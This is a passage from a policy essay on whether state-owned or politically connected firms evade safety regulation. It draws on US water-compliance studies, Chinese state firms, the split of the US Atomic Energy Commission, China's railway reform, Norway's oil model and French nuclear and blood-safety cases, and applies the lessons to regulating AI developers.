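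*Public or Private Drinking Water?* (2005), an early version of a study by Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec, found little difference overall between publicly and privately owned water systems in the United States. It covered every community water system in the country from 1997 to 2003 and adjusted for location, water source, county income and urbanisation. Public systems were somewhat more likely to exceed the limits on contaminants, and private systems were somewhat more likely to break the monitoring and reporting rules. The reverse was true among systems serving more than 100,000 people.

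The journal version, *The effects of ownership and benchmark competition* (2008), concluded that ownership does not generally affect compliance. It found fewer violations where consumers or regulators could compare a system with others nearby, even though the systems were not competing for customers.

Konisky and Teodoro reply that Wallsten and Kosec's analysis shows several differences between public and private systems, and that it broadly agrees with theirs after allowing for differences in method. They are partly right, because an average close to zero hides two real gaps if public systems do worse on one measure and private systems on another. But Konisky and Teodoro found public utilities worse on both measures, and Wallsten and Kosec did not.

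Later studies disagree about whether public or private water systems comply better. *Can Private Water Companies Deliver Quality?* covers the same four years as Konisky and Teodoro's water data but includes 52,011 systems instead of 4,277. It found that private systems did worse on water quality and much worse on procedures, though the result depended on system size. A 2018 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* of records from 1982 to 2015 linked private ownership to better compliance. Water Finance & Management's *New data suggests regulated water companies deliver higher quality water* reported that an expanded analysis, funded by the private water companies' trade association, had a similar result.

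System size probably explains much of the disagreement. Many of the smallest private systems serve a single trailer park or housing estate, and their records are a poor guide to how a large company behaves. For this purpose, Konisky and Teodoro were right to leave out systems serving fewer than 10,000 people. Even so, the water records are weak evidence that public operators break more rules. They also do not bear directly on the gap in clean-air fines, which involves different facilities and a different law.

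### Harder cases, less money, more honesty

Public bodies may break more rules because they do harder work. A city hospital may have to treat patients whom private hospitals turn away, and a town may take over a failing waterworks that no company wants. Konisky and Teodoro's adjustments for poverty and unemployment capture some of this difference, but they are county-wide, and two hospitals in the same county can face very different conditions. Adjusting for last year's violations also helps, because a facility with a permanently difficult job would probably have broken rules then too. Harder work could still explain some of the gap in violations, and some of the gap in fines as well if regulators think a struggling public hospital deserves less blame.

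Lack of money is already part of the theory, since *m* is the cost of getting it, but it changes who is at fault. If voters refuse to pay for a new filter, the manager may be as careful as any private one, and a fine would only make the filter harder to afford. Teodoro and Konisky (2015), in *Environmental Regulation*, therefore list subsidies for compliance, along with privatisation, as possible remedies. Konisky warned in Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* that privatisation has its own problems, such as a loss of accountability. A frontier AI developer would not have a small town's money troubles, but ministers might expect it to spend a large budget on speed, and its managers would then still have to fight for each month of testing.

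A difference in honesty could also produce the pattern in the data. If public utilities report every bad test result and private ones hide some, the public utilities will look worse even if their water is just as clean. But public utilities also had more failures to test and report, which makes this explanation less likely, because unusually honest utilities should have fewer such failures. Konisky and Teodoro also expect any bias in the state agencies' record-keeping to favor public utilities. A 2011 government audit found that states were passing on too few violations to the federal agency, and officials who wanted to protect a utility would more likely protect a public one. That last point is an assumption, and the audit did not find a bias in either direction.

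The same doubt affects older figures. Davies and Probst report in *Regulating Government* that two-thirds of the major facilities in significant breach of the Clean Water Act were public, and that public facilities were more likely than private ones to be in violation. But towns own most of America's large sewage works, so public bodies would probably account for a large share of serious violators however well they behaved.

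### Chinese firms that outrank their regulators

In the American data, the regulator usually belonged to a higher level of government than the operator. In China it is often the other way round. The central government owns the largest power, oil and steel companies, while city or district officials inspect their plants.

Eaton and Kostka (2017), in *Central Protectionism in China*, gathered 2,370 reported violations of environmental rules by centrally owned firms between 2004 and 2016. Six companies, four in electricity and two in oil and gas, accounted for 62% of them. Air pollution made up 60% of the cases, often because a coal-fired power station did not meet the standards for cleaning its exhaust gases.

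A large part of the problem in China is that the heads of state-owned firms can outrank the officials who regulate them. The Chinese scholar Wang Junhao compared the regulator to a cat hunting a mouse and said that "the mouse is bigger than the cat". In 2010, the heads of 54 of the roughly 120 firms owned by the central government held the rank of minister. The national environmental agency had become a full ministry only in 2008, and city environmental bureaus ranked far below it.

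Officials in one district of Shanxi province told Eaton and Kostka that they had a target for saving energy, but their two biggest energy users were power companies that belonged to State Grid, a centrally owned firm. The officials appealed to the city, then to the province, and finally to State Grid's headquarters in Beijing, without success. They also feared that if they pushed too hard, the companies would cut off the district's electricity. In the theory's terms, *c* was very high because the regulator depended on the firm it was trying to regulate.

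The firms' managers had little reason to help, because the agency that holds the central government's shares rated them mainly on profit and size. It evaluated them jointly with the Communist Party's personnel department, and the environment ministry had no part in the evaluations. The agency began counting energy savings and emissions in 2010, but Eaton and Kostka found that the older goals still mattered more.

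Local officials do sometimes win against state-owned firms. In 2013 the environmental bureau in the city of Anqing fined the oil company Sinopec 90,000 yuan (about $15,000) after an accident that polluted the air. Sinopec would hardly notice the sum, but the fine was so unusual that it made national news. The firm's general manager sat on a leading political committee in the city. To collect the fine, the bureau needed its new head, a former vice-mayor who got the national ministry's support, and the pictures of the pollution that residents had posted online.

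The dispute over the Changqing oil field involved much more money. A PetroChina subsidiary refused to pay 110 million yuan in pollution fees and 850 million in compensation for damage to soil and water. The province's vice-governor tried and failed to settle the matter. A district court then froze 22 of the oil field's bank accounts, and the company came back to negotiate. The court's success does not fit Wilson and Rachal's expectation that courts will be of little use.

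Eaton and Kostka acknowledge that they had no private firms for comparison. The six companies may dominate the list partly because they run so many plants, and earlier research had usually blamed small private factories for China's pollution. About 2,255 of the 2,370 cases also came from a website that collects reports by local environmental bureaus, so regulators had noticed and recorded most of the violations. The list is good evidence that centrally owned firms often break the rules, but not that they do so more often than other firms. The evidence for leniency comes from a small number of vivid interviews and individual disputes.

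### Connections without ownership

A company can have political protection without a state shareholder. Fisman and Wang (2015), in *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, studied workplace deaths at listed Chinese companies in dangerous industries such as mining, chemicals, metals and construction. They counted a company as connected if its chairman, chief executive or one of their deputies had been a mayor or vice-mayor of its home city, or had held a post of at least that rank in provincial or central government. The data include 1,475 yearly company records from 2008 to 2013, with 1,332 deaths.

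Connected companies had 0.084 deaths a year per thousand employees, compared with 0.024 at the others. They were also larger, so the raw figures exaggerate the effect. After adjusting for size, profitability, industry, province and other differences, Fisman and Wang put the death rate at connected companies at two to three times that of unconnected ones, depending on the sample. (Some press reports give a figure of five times, which comes from a 2013 draft that covered fewer years.)

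The gap also appeared within individual companies when a connected executive arrived or left. This rules out permanent differences between companies, such as a more dangerous mine, as the explanation, but not other changes that happen at the same time. For example, a company might hire a former mayor just as it starts a riskier project. If connected companies were also better at hiding deaths, the true gap would be larger. When Fisman and Wang counted only accidents that killed at least three people, which are harder to conceal, connected companies still had more than three times as many years with such an accident.

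The most likely explanation is that inspectors stayed away from connected companies. Among companies that were connected in some years and not in others, the press reported major safety violations in 4.6% of unconnected years and no connected years, counting only years without deaths. With so few cases, this difference could be chance (p = 0.11), and press reports are a rough substitute for inspection records. But companies in this group were also fined for pollution less often while connected, in 7% of years compared with 17%.

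The protection seems to have ended once workers died. In years with deaths, reports of safety violations were equally common at connected and unconnected companies, at about 16%. Over the thirty trading days after a fatal accident, connected companies' share prices fell by more than 8% relative to the others, and their connected executives became more likely to leave. Regulators who become strict only after an accident can still deter some carelessness, but they are much less useful against a danger whose first accident could be a catastrophe.

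State ownership does not explain these results. Fisman and Wang adjusted for the share that governments held in each company, and the effect of connections stayed the same. But connected companies had much more state ownership on average, so a simple comparison of state and private firms would attribute some of the effect of connections to ownership. A private national champion could have the same protection. An AI developer with no public shareholder but a former minister as chairman would be at risk of lax inspection, and a state-owned developer run by engineers without political connections might be at less risk.

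The leniency also depended on what regulators stood to gain or lose. Starting in 2005, Chinese provinces adopted "no safety, no promotion" rules, which barred local officials from promotion if they missed a target for workplace deaths. By mid-2014, 20 of the 31 provinces had them. In provinces that adopted the rules during the study, the average death rate fell by 86% at connected companies and 30% at the rest. Deaths were falling everywhere in those years, and provinces chose when to adopt the rules, so the rules may not account for the whole decline. But after adjusting for national trends and other differences, Fisman and Wang found that the extra danger at connected companies had almost disappeared. Part of this could be concealment, because officials whose promotions depend on death counts have a reason to underreport them.

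Connected companies still kept some privileges. In provinces with the new rules, they were about 15 percentage points less likely than other companies to receive a pollution fine, while in provinces without the rules there was hardly any difference. Fisman and Wang suspect that these companies had started using their influence to avoid environmental rules instead. Officials whose careers depend on preventing one kind of harm may still do companies favours over other kinds that aren't counted.

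## Separating the state as owner from the state as regulator

A regulator whose budget or career depends on a firm's owner has little reason to be strict with the firm. The usual remedy is *separation of roles*, which most governments carry out only partly. Separation is complete when nobody who is responsible for a firm's results can decide how the safety rules apply to it, or overrule, dismiss or defund the people who do.

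| Degree | How it works | What the owner or promoter can still do | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate staff | Different officials in one body handle promotion and inspection | Overrule the inspectors | The US Atomic Energy Commission from 1961 |
| Separate agency | The inspectors have their own organisation, but one minister oversees both it and the firm | Replace its chief or cut its budget | Norway's oil industry after 1972 |
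| Separate ministry | One minister oversees the inspectors and another holds the shares | Appeal to the head of government | China's railways since 2013 |
| Separate budget and appointments | Regulators serve fixed terms, and the owner's ministry does not set their budget | Lobby for a new law, or wait for the terms to end | The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| Regulator outside the country | A foreign or international body enforces the rules | Lobby it or withhold information | The EU's AI Office, in the case of Mistral |

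Countries often start near the top of the table and move down. France's nuclear inspectors took more than thirty years to move down. Britain set up its AI Security Institute inside the ministry that promotes the industry.

A regulator can also lose its independence without a change in the law. Members of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) serve five-year terms, and the president can legally remove them only for misconduct or neglect. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed one member, Christopher Hanson, mid-term without giving a reason. A month earlier he had ordered the commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months, as part of a plan to quadruple the country's nuclear capacity.

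A regulator outside the country is harder for ministers to influence. The European Union made Germany end its guarantee for the savings banks, against the wishes of the local politicians who owned them. But this works only for countries that have agreed to obey such a regulator, and neither the United States nor China is subject to one for AI.

### The OECD's standard

The OECD's 2024 guidelines call for a "clear separation" between the state's ownership of firms and its other functions, particularly regulation and policy-making. The guidelines say governments should not exempt their firms from the enforcement of laws. Governments should have a single body own all their firms if they can, and leave management to the firms' boards. Politicians who can materially influence a firm's operating conditions should not sit on its board. If G42 counts as state-controlled, then by that standard the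 national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates should not be its chairman.

The separation guideline appears in a chapter on competition, which is meant to stop governments from favouring their own firms over private rivals. A country could arguably satisfy it by moving its competition authority out of the ministry that owns the firms while leaving the safety inspectors inside. The guideline also does not specify who should appoint or fund the regulator.

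It is hard to say how far countries comply. A 2021 report to the OECD's council concluded that the countries that had signed up were making good progress, but according to the revised guidelines of 2024, implementation "still varies considerably between jurisdictions". Neither document's summary counts the countries that have separated the two roles. The next report is due in 2029.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

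From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission had a legal duty both to encourage private companies to build nuclear power stations and to license those stations. Its conflict of interest came from promoting the industry, not from ownership, since it did not own most of the stations. In 1961 it put the licensing staff under a separate director, who still answered to the same commissioners.

The arrangement broke down over emergency cooling, which is supposed to flood a reactor core with water if the normal supply fails. Small-scale tests in 1970 and 1971 suggested that the water might not reach the core. The commission's hearings opened in 1972, lasted eighteen months and produced more than 20,000 pages of testimony. *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson, 2022) recounts that critics accused the commission of suppressing its own engineers' doubts and intimidating those who disagreed. Congress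 abolished the commission in 1974. Licensing went to the new NRC, which opened in January 1975, and research and weapons production went to another agency.

American nuclear regulation became much stricter in the 1970s, but most of the change came before Congress split the joint commission. A court and a new chairman had toughened it some years earlier. In July 1971 a federal court ruled that the commission had to carry out its own environmental reviews instead of relying on the power companies' reports. Construction permits issued before the ruling had taken 14 months on average, and those that companies applied for afterwards took 33. The average for operating licences rose from 21 months to 82. In October 1971 the new chairman, James Schlesinger, told the industry not to expect the commission to fight its battles. The commission's output of new guidance on reactor design peaked in 1973,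 at 36 documents, before the split.

In a study of 115 reactors, Benson found that an increase in operating-licence review time as large as the one in the 1970s was associated with 42% fewer reported safety events. Longer reviews of construction permits made no apparent difference, so some of the delay may not have improved safety.

The reports cannot show whether reactors performed better after the split, because uniform reporting rules began only in 1984, nine years after the NRC opened. The typical reactor filed 97% fewer reports in 2020 than in 1984, but the NRC was a separate agency throughout that period, so most of the decline must have other causes.

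Separating the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion did not prevent the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. That is unsurprising, since many of its staff had come from the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

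Better evidence for the split comes from the NRC's treatment of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal power company that Wilson and Rachal considered so hard to regulate. In 1985, after years of criticism from the NRC, the TVA shut down all five of its working reactors, and it needed the NRC's agreement to restart them. The first restarted in 1988 and the last in 2007. Nobody can know what the old commission would have done, but a federal regulator kept a federal company's plants idle for years at great expense, which is more than one would expect from Wilson and Rachal's argument.

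### The nuclear weapons plants

The 1974 law left ownership and regulation combined in the military half of the old commission. The reactors and factories that made nuclear weapons went to the new research agency and then, in 1977, to the Department of Energy. The department owned the plants, needed what they produced and decided whether they were safe. Contractors such as the chemical company DuPont ran the plants. The government covered most of the contractors' liabilities, so they also had something close to a soft budget constraint.

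The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 drew attention to these plants, partly because a reactor at Hanford, in Washington state, shared some features with the Soviet design. The National Academy of Sciences reviewed the weapons reactors and reported in 1987 that the department relied almost entirely on its contractors to identify safety problems. In September 1988 Congress created an outside body, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. At almost the same time, a congressional hearing revealed an internal DuPont memo about the Savannah River plant in South Carolina. The memo listed 30 serious reactor incidents, dating back to 1957, that the public had never heard of.

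The president appoints the board's five members, the Senate confirms them, and Congress sets the board's budget. The board investigates and makes recommendations, but it cannot fine anyone or close a plant. The energy secretary must publicly accept or reject each recommendation. Secretaries have accepted nearly all of them, though some of the repairs took many years.

Accident numbers are almost useless for judging whether the board made the plants safer, because weapons production collapsed soon after the board started work, leaving fewer chances for accidents. The Cold War ended, the Savannah River reactors hardly ran again, and Rocky Flats, the Colorado factory that made plutonium parts for warheads, stopped production in 1989. Failures have also occurred since then. In 2014 a drum of waste burst at the department's underground store in New Mexico, which the board oversees, and the store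 closed for almost three years.

At Rocky Flats, ordinary law enforcement acted before the board had any members. In June 1989 the FBI raided the weapons factory, which belonged to another part of the federal government, over suspected environmental crimes. The contractor, Rockwell, pleaded guilty in 1992 and paid a fine of $18.5 million, none of which came from the department.

The board's weak point was access, since an overseer whose only power is publicity can do little about a hazard it isn't allowed to examine. In May 2018 the Department of Energy issued an order restricting what the board could see and whom it could talk to. Congress strengthened the board's right of access by law in December 2019, and without that support the board might have lost the dispute.

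### China's Ministry of Railways

China's Ministry of Railways combined more roles than either American body. It planned the lines, borrowed the money, bought the equipment, ran the trains, and wrote and enforced the safety rules. Until 2012 it also controlled special railway courts.

On 23 July 2011, lightning struck a signalling unit beside the high-speed line near Wenzhou, in eastern China. Such equipment should fail safe, showing the track as occupied when it breaks. This unit showed a section as empty while a train was standing there. Controllers sent the next train forward, and it hit the first at 99 kilometres an hour, killing forty people.

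China Daily's *Wenzhou train crash 'due to design failures'* (2011) reported that the official investigation found serious design flaws in the equipment, which came from a subsidiary of the state-owned China Railway Signal and Communication. Investigators blamed sloppy management at the design institute. Beijing Review (2011) reported that they also found lax safety controls and a poor emergency response. The ministry had broken rules in the tender and technical review that let the equipment onto the line. It was in a hurry to open new lines, and no outside regulator had to approve the signals.

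The government held 54 people responsible. Railway Gazette noted that they included Liu Zhijun, the former railways minister, whom the government had already dismissed over corruption charges. Protection ended once people had died, as it did for the politically connected companies that Fisman and Wang studied.

In March 2013 the government dissolved the railways ministry. A new state-owned company, China Railway Corporation, took over the trains, and a new regulator, the National Railway Administration, took over safety under the Ministry of Transport. The finance ministry represents the state as the company's owner, so the formal separation between owner and regulator is substantial. But the last railways minister became the company's first head and kept a minister's rank, while the regulator ranks half a step lower. The regulator's first director, Lu Dongfu, left in 2016 to run the company,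 and Liu Zhenfang made the same move in July 2022. A director who hopes to do the same has a reason not to antagonise the company.

The safety record since then has been good. The high-speed network has grown from about 8,500 kilometres in 2011 to more than 45,000 with no other crash on the scale of Wenzhou, though a landslide derailed a train in Guizhou province in 2022 and killed its driver. But the government cut train speeds, suspended approvals of new lines and ordered a national safety review within weeks of the Wenzhou crash, when the old ministry still had all its powers. Those measures, rather than the 2013 reform, may explain much of the good record. One large crash is also too few to estimate a rate from, so even a long period without another is weak evidence that safety has improved.

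All three reforms have this problem. Governments separate roles after a disaster or a scandal, when they are also writing new rules, spending more on safety and watching the industry closely. Accidents would probably have fallen for a while even if the roles had stayed combined.

### The Norwegian model and its test

Comparing countries avoids part of this problem, and researchers have done it most thoroughly for oil. Norway set up its system in 1972, before any major disaster. A ministry makes policy and grants licences, a technical agency, the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate, supervises the companies, and the state oil company Statoil (now Equinor) looks for oil and sells it. Statoil therefore never regulated its competitors, unlike some national oil companies. Development agencies later recommended this "Norwegian model" all over the world.

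*Exporting the 'Norwegian Model'* (Thurber, Hults and Heller, 2011) examines whether other countries should copy the model. It compares how well the oil sector had developed in ten oil-producing countries, some that had separated the three functions and some that had not. *Institutional Design in Low-Capacity Oil Hotspots* (Heller and Marcel, 2012) sets out benchmarks, based partly on that study, which include efficient production, a fair share of revenue for the state and effective monitoring of the companies.

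Separation was not necessary for success. Which arrangement worked depended on how capable a country's institutions were and whether its leaders faced real political competition.

| | Capable institutions | Weak institutions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real political competition | Separation works, as in Norway | The hardest case, as in Nigeria: no single body can control the sector, and separation often cannot take hold |
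| Unchallenged leader | One body can often do all three jobs adequately, though perhaps not after a change of leader | Better to keep the functions together until institutions improve |

The main objection to prescribing separation everywhere is that if a country with few trained engineers creates three bodies, it may end up with three weak ones. Thurber and Istad's *Norway's Evolving Champion* similarly attributes Norway's own success to much more than separation. Norway was already a stable democracy with an experienced civil service when it found oil.

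The comparison covers only ten countries, and capable institutions probably make a country more likely both to separate roles properly and to run its oil industry well. The comparison therefore cannot isolate how much separation adds, even in the countries where it seems to work.

A later study of five African countries that had recently found oil or gas supports the objection. *Assessing the Impact of the Oil Governance Agenda on Africa's New Producers* (Hickey and Mohan, 2021) followed Ghana, Kenya, Mozambique, Tanzania and Uganda from 2006 to 2019. All five broadly adopted the Norwegian model on the advice of foreign donors. The reforms were as likely to undermine the countries' ability to govern oil as to improve it, and performance held up or improved only where a competent group of officials already existed. The new agencies paid well and often took the ministries' best people, and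 rival politicians fought over the new posts. However, the regulators usually ended up stronger than the state oil companies, which is what someone worried about safety would want.

*Managing petroleum sector performance* (Doric and Dimovski, 2018), a study of ten European countries, is more favourable to separation. It cites Kemal's (2016) estimate that a country raises its domestic income by around 10% if it creates a separate regulator and limits its national oil company to business. But Doric and Dimovski chose countries with similar institutions and political stability, because the earlier research had found that separation depended on them. The study therefore cannot show whether separation would help where institutions are weak. Its sample also includes Malta, which produces no oil.

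The larger difficulty in applying these studies to AI is that they mostly measure production and revenue. A state oil company can pump efficiently and pay its taxes while its rigs kill people. *The Limits of Institutional Design in Oil Sector Governance*, an earlier version of the ten-country study, did not cover how combining the functions affects human welfare.

Heller and Marcel come closer to addressing safety because they assess accountability separately from technical and economic success. In about a dozen cases from countries with low capacity, concentrating resources in the national oil company had the better technical and economic record. But too much concentration weakened accountability. Separation could improve accountability when it took root, which often didn't happen. A government that cares more about restraining a firm than about its output therefore has more reason to attempt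 separation than the ten-country study implies, though the attempt has a high risk of failing.

Oil-producing countries have gone further than the original model for safety reasons. Britain's Department of Energy was both promoting North Sea oil and regulating safety on its platforms when an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The public inquiry recommended moving the inspectors to the national workplace safety regulator, and the government did so in 1991. Norway, whose model other countries were copying, moved safety from its Petroleum Directorate to a new authority under the labour ministry in 2004. It had evidently decided that a regulator responsible for oil production should not also decide when to stop drilling.

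### Where separation worked

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's oversight of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) is the best example here of a separate regulator restraining a state-owned firm. The commission had its own engineers and inspectors at the plants, and it could keep a reactor shut, so the TVA lost money until it satisfied the commission. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees nuclear weapons sites, also had engineers but could not close a facility. It got results mainly by making the energy secretary answer in public.

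Both American regulators also had support from outside the executive branch. A court made the Atomic Energy Commission stricter before Congress split it, and Congress restored the weapons board's access when the Department of Energy tried to limit it. Political competition probably matters in the oil studies for the same reason, since an opposition party can gain from exposing a regulator that has become lenient. China's railway regulator has much less of this support. After the Wenzhou crash, which killed 40 people, the authorities told newspapers to limit their coverage, and the local lawyers' association told its members not to take the victims' cases. The regulator depends largely on the interest of the country's leaders, which was strong after the crash but may not last.

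Expertise is the condition a rich country is most likely to overlook. Heller and Marcel score a government's general competence separately from its knowledge of the oil industry, and a country can do well on one and badly on the other. The United States has a capable civil service by world standards, but most of the people who understand frontier AI work for the companies that build it. National oil companies had the same advantage over regulators, since they could usually pay more than the civil service. If the federal government bought part of an AI developer, it could put the shares and the inspectors in different departments within weeks. Hiring inspectors able to judge a training run would take far longer, and the company it partly owned would be competing to hire the same people.

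## National champions and safety authorities in France

The US government would struggle to hire expert inspectors, but France has rarely been short of them. For decades, French industrial inspectors came from the same few engineering schools as the managers they inspected and the officials who directed both groups. As a result, the inspectors understood the plants but also had friends among the managers.

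### How dirigisme worked

Jean Monnet set up the French planning commission in 1946. His first plan concentrated on coal, electricity, steel, cement, transport and farm machinery. Officials, employers and trade unionists agreed on targets for each industry, but private firms were free to ignore them. Pierre Massé, who ran the commission in the 1960s, thought planning was useful mainly because it reduced uncertainty. A steelmaker that knew how much coal and electricity France planned to produce could build a new mill with more confidence.

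Access to credit probably influenced firms more than the plan's targets did. By the end of 1945 the state had nationalised the Banque de France and the four largest deposit banks, including Crédit Lyonnais, and the Treasury also lent heavily itself. Projects that fitted the plan could get cheap long-term loans, while others might wait years for loans on worse terms.

The state was also the main customer in several industries. It bought telephone exchanges, military aircraft and, through Électricité de France (EDF), power stations. It had formed EDF in 1946 from hundreds of private electricity companies. After the 1973 oil shock, Pierre Messmer's government decided, without a vote in parliament, to build nuclear reactors in series. EDF ordered them from one manufacturer, Framatome, and ended up with 58.

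The same people moved among all these bodies. Each year the *corps des mines*, a branch of the civil service, takes about a dozen of the best graduates of the École polytechnique. They start out in the ministries, and many later run companies that those ministries direct. One member, Pierre Guillaumat, headed the atomic energy commission, the armed forces ministry and the state oil company Elf in turn. André-Claude Lacoste, who ran nuclear safety inspection from 1993 to 2012, was also a member.

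The French government did not have a separate office to manage its shareholdings until September 2004, when it created the Agence des participations de l'État. It wanted to separate the state's role as a shareholder from its roles as regulator, tax collector and customer. The agency manages holdings in companies such as EDF and SNCF, and it bought the extra shares with which the state outvoted Renault's board in 2015. In 2019 it had 53 staff, and 44% of its managers came from the engineering corps. But the agency answers to the economy minister, who is also responsible for promoting French industry, so the reform separated ownership somewhat from safety inspection but hardly at all from industrial promotion.

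### The blood test of 1985

At the start of 1985, French blood centres could not tell which donations contained HIV. The American company Abbott Laboratories had a test for antibodies to the virus. Diagnostics Pasteur, the commercial arm of the Pasteur Institute, whose scientists had first isolated the virus, was still developing its own test. Both tests needed approval from the National Health Laboratory, a state body.

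| Date in 1985 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 11 February | Abbott applies to sell its test in France |
| Early March | The United States approves Abbott's test |
| 9 May | Officials from several ministries meet and decide to hold back Abbott's application |
| 21 June | The laboratory approves the French test |
| 25 July | The laboratory approves Abbott's test |
| 1 August | Testing of all donated blood becomes compulsory |

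Abbott waited more than five months, and its French rival got a head start of nearly five weeks. The minutes of the May meeting recorded that the prime minister's office wanted the laboratory to keep Abbott's file for a while longer. According to the Los Angeles Times (1999), the aim was to stop the American company from shutting a French competitor out of the market. Officials also doubted the test's accuracy, with some reason, since early versions wrongly flagged many healthy donors. But according to Time, government scientists had already vetted the test.

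The courts never settled who was to blame for the delay. In 1999 a special court for ministers tried the former prime minister Laurent Fabius and two members of his government. *Frogs Out of Hot Water*, an article in POZ, an American magazine for people with HIV, quotes Fabius saying he "was not responsible for the decision to block the Abbott test". The court acquitted him and the social affairs minister, Georgina Dufoix. It found the junior health minister, Edmond Hervé, guilty of manslaughter but imposed no sentence. Another POZ article describes a frantic campaign by the Pasteur Institute to persuade ministries to delay approval until its own test was ready. The commercial motive is well documented for the government as a whole, but nobody has proved it against a particular minister.

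It is also hard to say how many people the delay harmed. The Los Angeles Times wrote that hundreds of people had received contaminated blood or blood products by August, while Time blamed several months of government inaction for about 4,400 infections. Time's figure is probably much too high for the testing delay alone, because it is close to common estimates of everyone in France who caught HIV through blood or blood products, and many of them were infected before a test existed. If officials had approved Abbott's test and made testing compulsory on 9 May, they would have gained twelve weeks.

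Many of the victims were haemophiliacs, whose clotting medicine combined plasma from thousands of donors. Heating the medicine would have killed the virus, but the national transfusion centre kept distributing unheated stock that it knew was contaminated. This decision was separate from the one about the test, and in 1992 a court sent the centre's director, Michel Garretta, to prison for it. The following year, France's highest administrative court held the state liable for letting such products circulate between November 1984 and October 1985. By then, the government's first compensation scheme had paid 1,037 haemophiliacs.

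France was not unusually slow. Britain began routine testing only in October 1985, and its Infected Blood Inquiry lists a *New Scientist* article reporting that Abbott accused the British government, too, of delaying the company's test in favour of a domestic one. Any government that promotes an industry and also approves its rivals' products can be tempted to delay those products, even if it isn't *dirigiste* and doesn't own the firm it favours.

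The method was also very easy, because the laboratory only had to leave an application unanswered. Nobody had to overrule an inspector or declare a dangerous product safe. A pending application looks much the same whether the reason for the delay is scientific or commercial.

### Nuclear inspectors in the industry ministry

In nuclear power, safety oversight was at first even closer to the industry. France's first specialised nuclear safety service, formed in 1973, was an office in the industry ministry, which was also responsible for getting the reactors built. The service got its technical advice from an institute inside the atomic energy commission, which designed reactors and owned part of Framatome.

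In 1979 trade unions revealed that Framatome had found small cracks beneath the steel lining of components for new reactors. The unions objected to loading fuel at Gravelines and Tricastin until the cracks were dealt with. The industry minister, André Giraud, belonged to the *corps des mines* and had run the atomic energy commission until the year before. His ministry's safety service let both reactors start, and they began operating in 1980.

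Both reactors have run for decades since then, so the engineers who considered the cracks harmless were probably right. But almost everyone they had to convince worked for the ministry, the commission or the companies building the programme, so it is hard to see who would have stopped the engineers if they had been wrong.

Governments separated the roles slowly. From 1991 the safety service also answered to the environment minister. In 2002 the technical institute left the atomic energy commission and became the IRSN, an independent body of experts. A law of June 2006 took the inspectors out of the ministries and created the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire (ASN). Five commissioners run it, each for a single six-year term. The president of the republic chooses three of them, and the heads of the two houses of parliament choose one each. The government cannot dismiss them for a decision it dislikes.

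Lacoste, who had run the old service inside the ministries, became the first chairman of the new, legally independent authority, and his successors also came from the *corps des mines*. France is therefore a fairly useful test of whether rules about appointment and dismissal can work when regulators and managers still share a background.

### The Creusot forge

The new authority's first big test involved a forge at Le Creusot, in Burgundy, that had made heavy steel parts for French reactors since the 1960s. The forge belonged to Areva, a state-controlled nuclear company. In April 2015 ASN announced that the steel in the pressure vessel of a new reactor at Flamanville, in Normandy, in places contained too much carbon, which makes steel more brittle.

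ASN told Areva to review the forge's work, and judged that the first review did not go back far enough. In spring 2016 Areva admitted to irregularities in about 400 manufacturing files, some dating from 1965. Test results in the files were inconsistent, missing or altered. About 50 of the files covered parts in working French reactors.

ASN then took action that cost state-controlled companies a lot of money. In July 2016 it suspended the certificate for a steam generator at Fessenheim, near the German border, and the reactor stayed shut until spring 2018. In October 2016 it ordered EDF to check five other reactors for excess carbon within three months instead of waiting for their next scheduled shutdowns. This took reactors out of service as winter approached, when France needs the most electricity.

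The forge case reflects less well on earlier inspectors. The false records went back about fifty years, under every version of the safety service, and ASN had existed for nine years when the discovery at Flamanville led to the audit. An inspector who reads a company's files depends on the company to keep them honestly. Shared training may also have made it harder for inspectors to suspect people much like themselves, although nobody has shown that it did.

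### Cracks at Civaux

On 21 October 2021 EDF reported possible cracks in pipes at Civaux, in western France, where one reactor was shut for a ten-yearly inspection. In December ASN explained that the pipes belonged to the safety injection system, which supplies cooling water in an emergency. The cause was stress corrosion, in which steel under tension cracks slowly in hot water. EDF soon shut its four largest reactors, all of the same design, and then found similar damage elsewhere. In late summer 2022 more than half of its 56 reactors were out of service, some because of corrosion and others for ordinary maintenance.

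This happened when Russia had cut gas supplies to Europe and electricity prices were at record levels. France became a net importer of power for the first time in more than forty years, and EDF produced less nuclear electricity than in any year since 1988. EDF estimated that the lost output reduced its earnings by about €29 billion, and it ended 2022 with a net loss of €17.9 billion. The state owned about 84% of the company, so it bore most of that loss. Ministers also faced voters worried about blackouts.

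Ministers pressed EDF to bring the reactors back for the winter, but they did not overrule the safety case for the repairs. Several reactors came back late because the repairs took longer than planned. In March 2023, after EDF had found a crack 23 millimetres deep in a pipe wall 27 millimetres thick, ASN told it to revise its inspection plan, and EDF brought forward more checks.

This is good evidence that a state can let a firm it owns lose enormous sums for safety, but weaker evidence that a regulator forced the firm to accept those losses. EDF itself reported the cracks and chose to shut the first reactors, with ASN's support. Its managers had a strong reason to be careful, because French reactors share a few standard designs and a serious accident at one could have closed dozens. The 2016 orders are better evidence of ASN's power, though the sums were smaller.

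In summer 2022, during the crisis, ASN temporarily let five nuclear plants release warmer water into rivers than the rules permitted, so that they could keep running in a heatwave. ASN relaxed the temperature limits but held firm on cracked pipes, as Konisky and Teodoro's theory would predict, because the harm from warm water was much smaller and the cost of stopping the plants was unusually high.

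### EDF and ASN after 2022

In February 2022 President Macron announced that France would build six new nuclear reactors and consider building eight more. That July his prime minister, Élisabeth Borne, said the state would buy the rest of EDF. The state paid €12 a share, or €9.7 billion, and owned the whole company by June 2023. Ministers argued that EDF could not finance new reactors while it was in debt and answering to private shareholders.

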